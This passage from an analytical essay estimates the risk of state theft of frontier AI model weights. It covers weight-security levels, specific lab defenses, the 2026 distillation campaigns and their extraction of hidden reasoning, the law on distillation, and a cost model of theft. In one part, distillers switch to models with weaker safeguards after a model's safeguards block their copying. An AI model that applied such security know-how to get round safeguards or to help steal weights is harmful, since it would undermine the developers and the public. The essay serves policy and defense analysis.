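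The best counterargument is that AI companies get the strongest models before anyone else. Anthropic found that the hackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable or Mythos models. A company can test its own systems with its best model before outsiders have anything comparable. The victims in these cases, including hotel Wi-Fi suppliers, drone makers and an airline, were also less prepared for spies than a leading AI company should be.

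Anthropic was less optimistic, though, and warned in its August risk report that models were improving faster than defenses, according to the summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Better models probably help attackers from second-rank states and criminal groups more than those from China or Russia, whose best hackers could already get into most networks.

### More places to attack

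In February 2026 Anthropic offered customers Opus 4.6, then its best model, through its own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Special versions of older models ran on Amazon's networks for secret and top-secret government work. By August the company expected its exposure to grow as it added computing power at providers whose security varied in maturity.

If each location independently had, for illustration, a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 7.8% with four locations and 14.9% with eight. Real locations differ, and a thief looks for the weakest, so one careless provider could matter more than the number of locations. The October intrusion at Fireworks, for example, began at an outside cloud provider.

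But the big cloud companies have larger security teams than any AI startup, and weights may be safer on their servers than on the startup's own. The danger comes mainly from newer and smaller providers, which AI companies need because they are short of computing power.

### How well the companies guard their weights

Anthropic uses its own security scale, and the current standard for its strongest models is ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's level 3. ASL-3 is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. In February Anthropic excluded three kinds of attacker from the standard's scope: state programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that handle weights.

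RAND's level 3 covers insiders with access, so by Anthropic's own description its protection fell short of that level in at least one respect. Brianna Rosen once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined how Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models. She told the Financial Times that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Mehta reported. Anthropic disputes the rating, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But Rosen spoke on the record, and her assessment fits what Anthropic had already published.

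Anthropic does have real defenses. It listed ten in February, and several would have obstructed the theft in AI 2027, where the thieves use an administrator's credentials and send the file out in under two hours:

- A second employee must approve access to weights.
- Accounts with special powers must log in again every hour.
- The system refuses sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials.
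- The network limits how fast data can leave.

At 10 megabytes per second, for example, the story's 3-terabyte file would take about three and a half days to send. (Anthropic has not published its actual limit.) Thieves could still recruit a second insider or compress the file, but they would need more time, which would give the defenders more chances to notice.

In August the list contained the same ten defenses, and Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them. The company may have strengthened the defenses in the meantime, but it had moved from Opus 4.6 to Model 2 while still excluding state attackers from its security promises. thezvi wrote that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and objected to leaving it under ASL-3.

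The real companies are at security level 3 or below, slightly behind AI 2027's forecast of 3.3 for the leader in December 2026. Rosen thought catching up would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. These measures would slow their research, which is probably why they have not taken them.

Government help has been modest so far. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said companies should be required to do more. Rosen wanted the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help. Most of the US government's public action on the copying of AI models in 2026 dealt with distillation.

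### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

In September Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gave counts for five. Because the periods differ, the daily average is the fairer comparison.

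| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Daily average | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 | 273 |
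| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Of the other two companies, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the exchanges.

Much of the effort went into obtaining Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Anthropic hides or summarizes this text because it is especially useful for training another model. Several companies found ways to recover some of it.

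Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

The counts come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't check, and the company gains commercially if governments punish its competitors. Not every exchange served as training data. Alibaba also used Claude to build research software, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected. Even if the true figures were half as large, the campaigns would still have grown several times over since February.

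### The American advisory and China's reply

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies also suggested that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. MeriTalk reported that the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

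All of the six except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September list. This gives some confidence about who was involved, but the two accounts may not be independent, because the agencies may have relied partly on what American companies told them.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. A spokesperson said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry spoke of unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Earlier in the year, when the State Department raised the issue with other governments,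 the Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar.

The commerce ministry was right that distillation is common. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another. But the ministry defended the practice without addressing the fake accounts and stolen payment details, and ordinary distillation doesn't need thousands of false identities.

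### Why distillation is not model theft in law

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes the clearest legal argument against calling distillation theft. Distillers never enter the developer's systems or download the weights, so the developer would have to show that they took some other property.

Copyright doesn't help, because distillation can't copy a model's code, and American law protects AI output only when a human has contributed enough to it. Patents don't help either, since training on a model's answers does not copy a patented method.

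Trade secret law is the closest fit, but it protects information that the owner keeps secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website. Unlike the distillation cases, that case involved a private database and allegedly copied software.

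Sokhansanj saw more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the act, especially since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, but using false accounts to get around a ban might be. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public website to extract protected records. Under that reading, the distillers' offense would be the fraudulent access, not the copying.

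Two of Sokhansanj's points have weakened since July, though distillation is still not theft of weights. Sokhansanj conceded that the trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had extracted hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj also doubted that distillation matters much, because DeepSeek made strong models with only 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic has since counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks.

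### A step toward theft or a substitute for it

The campaigns could be a warning of theft to come. Chinese companies were willing to use fraud on a large scale to get American capabilities, and their government probably knew and did not stop them. A government that tolerates this might also approve a break-in.

But the campaigns are better evidence about the companies than about the state. One customer whose requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analyzing footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras, some outside military sites. Chinese intelligence is very unlikely to have approved a scheme that sent such material to an American company. Moonshot's managers seem to have been acting for themselves, and a company that wants a better product next month has little use for a risky intelligence operation that may take a year.

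The argument that distillation replaces theft has better evidence. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They chose the easiest source that was good enough, and theft adds little while such sources exist.

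A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Let *S* be the value of the stolen model to the state, *D* the value of what it can get by distillation, *p* the chance that a theft succeeds, and *C* the cost of trying, including the risk of exposure. Theft is worth attempting if

*p* × (*S* − *D*) > *C*

Suppose *S* is 100, *D* is 70, *p* is 0.3 and *C* is 12. The expected gain from theft is 9, which is less than *C*, so theft is not worthwhile for the state. If better defenses against distillation reduce *D* to 40, the gain rises to 18, which is more than *C*, and theft becomes worthwhile. Anthropic also warned in August that weight theft becomes more attractive as companies close the other routes to their models. American policy against distillation could therefore raise the risk of theft unless companies secure their weights better at the same time.

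Outsiders also can't distill a model they can't query. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. For Model 2, *D* includes only what a rival can learn from weaker models. Distillation is therefore a poor substitute for stealing the models a state would want most, though a good one for stealing models on sale.

### What holds a thief back

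A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. AI 2027's security forecast put the size of a frontier model in December 2026 at 8 terabytes, which would take about 100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one copy. Any major state can get that many, but running thousands of copies to speed up research takes far more, and Chinese companies are short of advanced chips. When Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' questions to Claude, the answers came from American data centers, whereas stolen weights would have to run on Chinese chips. Theft is therefore less attractive to a company that lacks computing power than to an intelligence agency that wants a few dozen copies for hacking.

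A stolen model also falls behind quickly. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model. By April the company had Mythos Preview, which thezvi judged to be an improvement worth several ordinary releases, and by mid-July it had Model 2. A thief who took Opus 4.6 in February would have held a model well behind the best within two months. The model would still have been useful, since Zhipu was copying from Opus 4.6 that summer.

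Being caught would also have consequences for the attacker, though nobody knows how serious they would be. In AI 2027, China gets only one chance to steal a model. Banerjee also raised that possibility but would not be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is hard.

Companies have faced only mild consequences for distilling. Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, and Alibaba moved its traffic to another. The American agencies published an advisory, but both governments still planned talks on AI. In April a House committee approved a bill that could lead to sanctions, but Chinese companies kept distilling through the summer. A proven theft of weights would be a more serious offense, especially if the model could break encryption. If AI makes thefts harder to attribute, however, a state has less reason to expect that anyone will prove it was responsible.

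### Which changes matter most

The growing value of models that companies keep to themselves raises the rate more than any other change. It gives the states best able to steal a stronger motive, and they can't get what these models offer through distillation. AI's help to attackers has the next largest effect, mainly because it lets more states mount a serious attempt. The spread of weights across data centers probably adds less.

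Better company defenses somewhat reduce the rate of theft by criminals and careless thieves. Their effect on determined states is doubtful, since Anthropic itself still excludes such attackers from those its security is meant to stop. Distillation holds the rate down for now because it is an alternative to stealing weights, but this effect will shrink if companies stop distillation.

The cautious version of the earlier formula can account for a change in the rate. If thefts become *m* times as frequent, *mt* replaces *t*, and the chance of a theft in the next *t* years is *mt* / (*T*₀ + *qT* + *mt*). The table assumes, as before, that 30% of past thefts would be known by now. In each range, the lower figure is based on a starting chance of 10% a year and the higher on 20%.

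| Future rate compared with the past | State theft in the next year | State theft before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% to 9% | 13% to 23% |
| The same | 9% to 16% | 23% to 37% |
| Double | 16% to 28% | 38% to 54% |
| Triple | 23% to 37% | 48% to 64% |

Doubling the past rate is a reasonable guess for the next year or two, though nobody can calculate it from the record. The rate could triple if companies keep much stronger models internally without improving their security. Halving it would probably require defenses built with government help to stop states. Most of the professionals at the 2024 workshop doubted that even a $100 billion government effort could bring an AI project to RAND's top security level in under six months. If the US government began such an effort in January 2027, a determined state could probably still steal the weights for much of that year.
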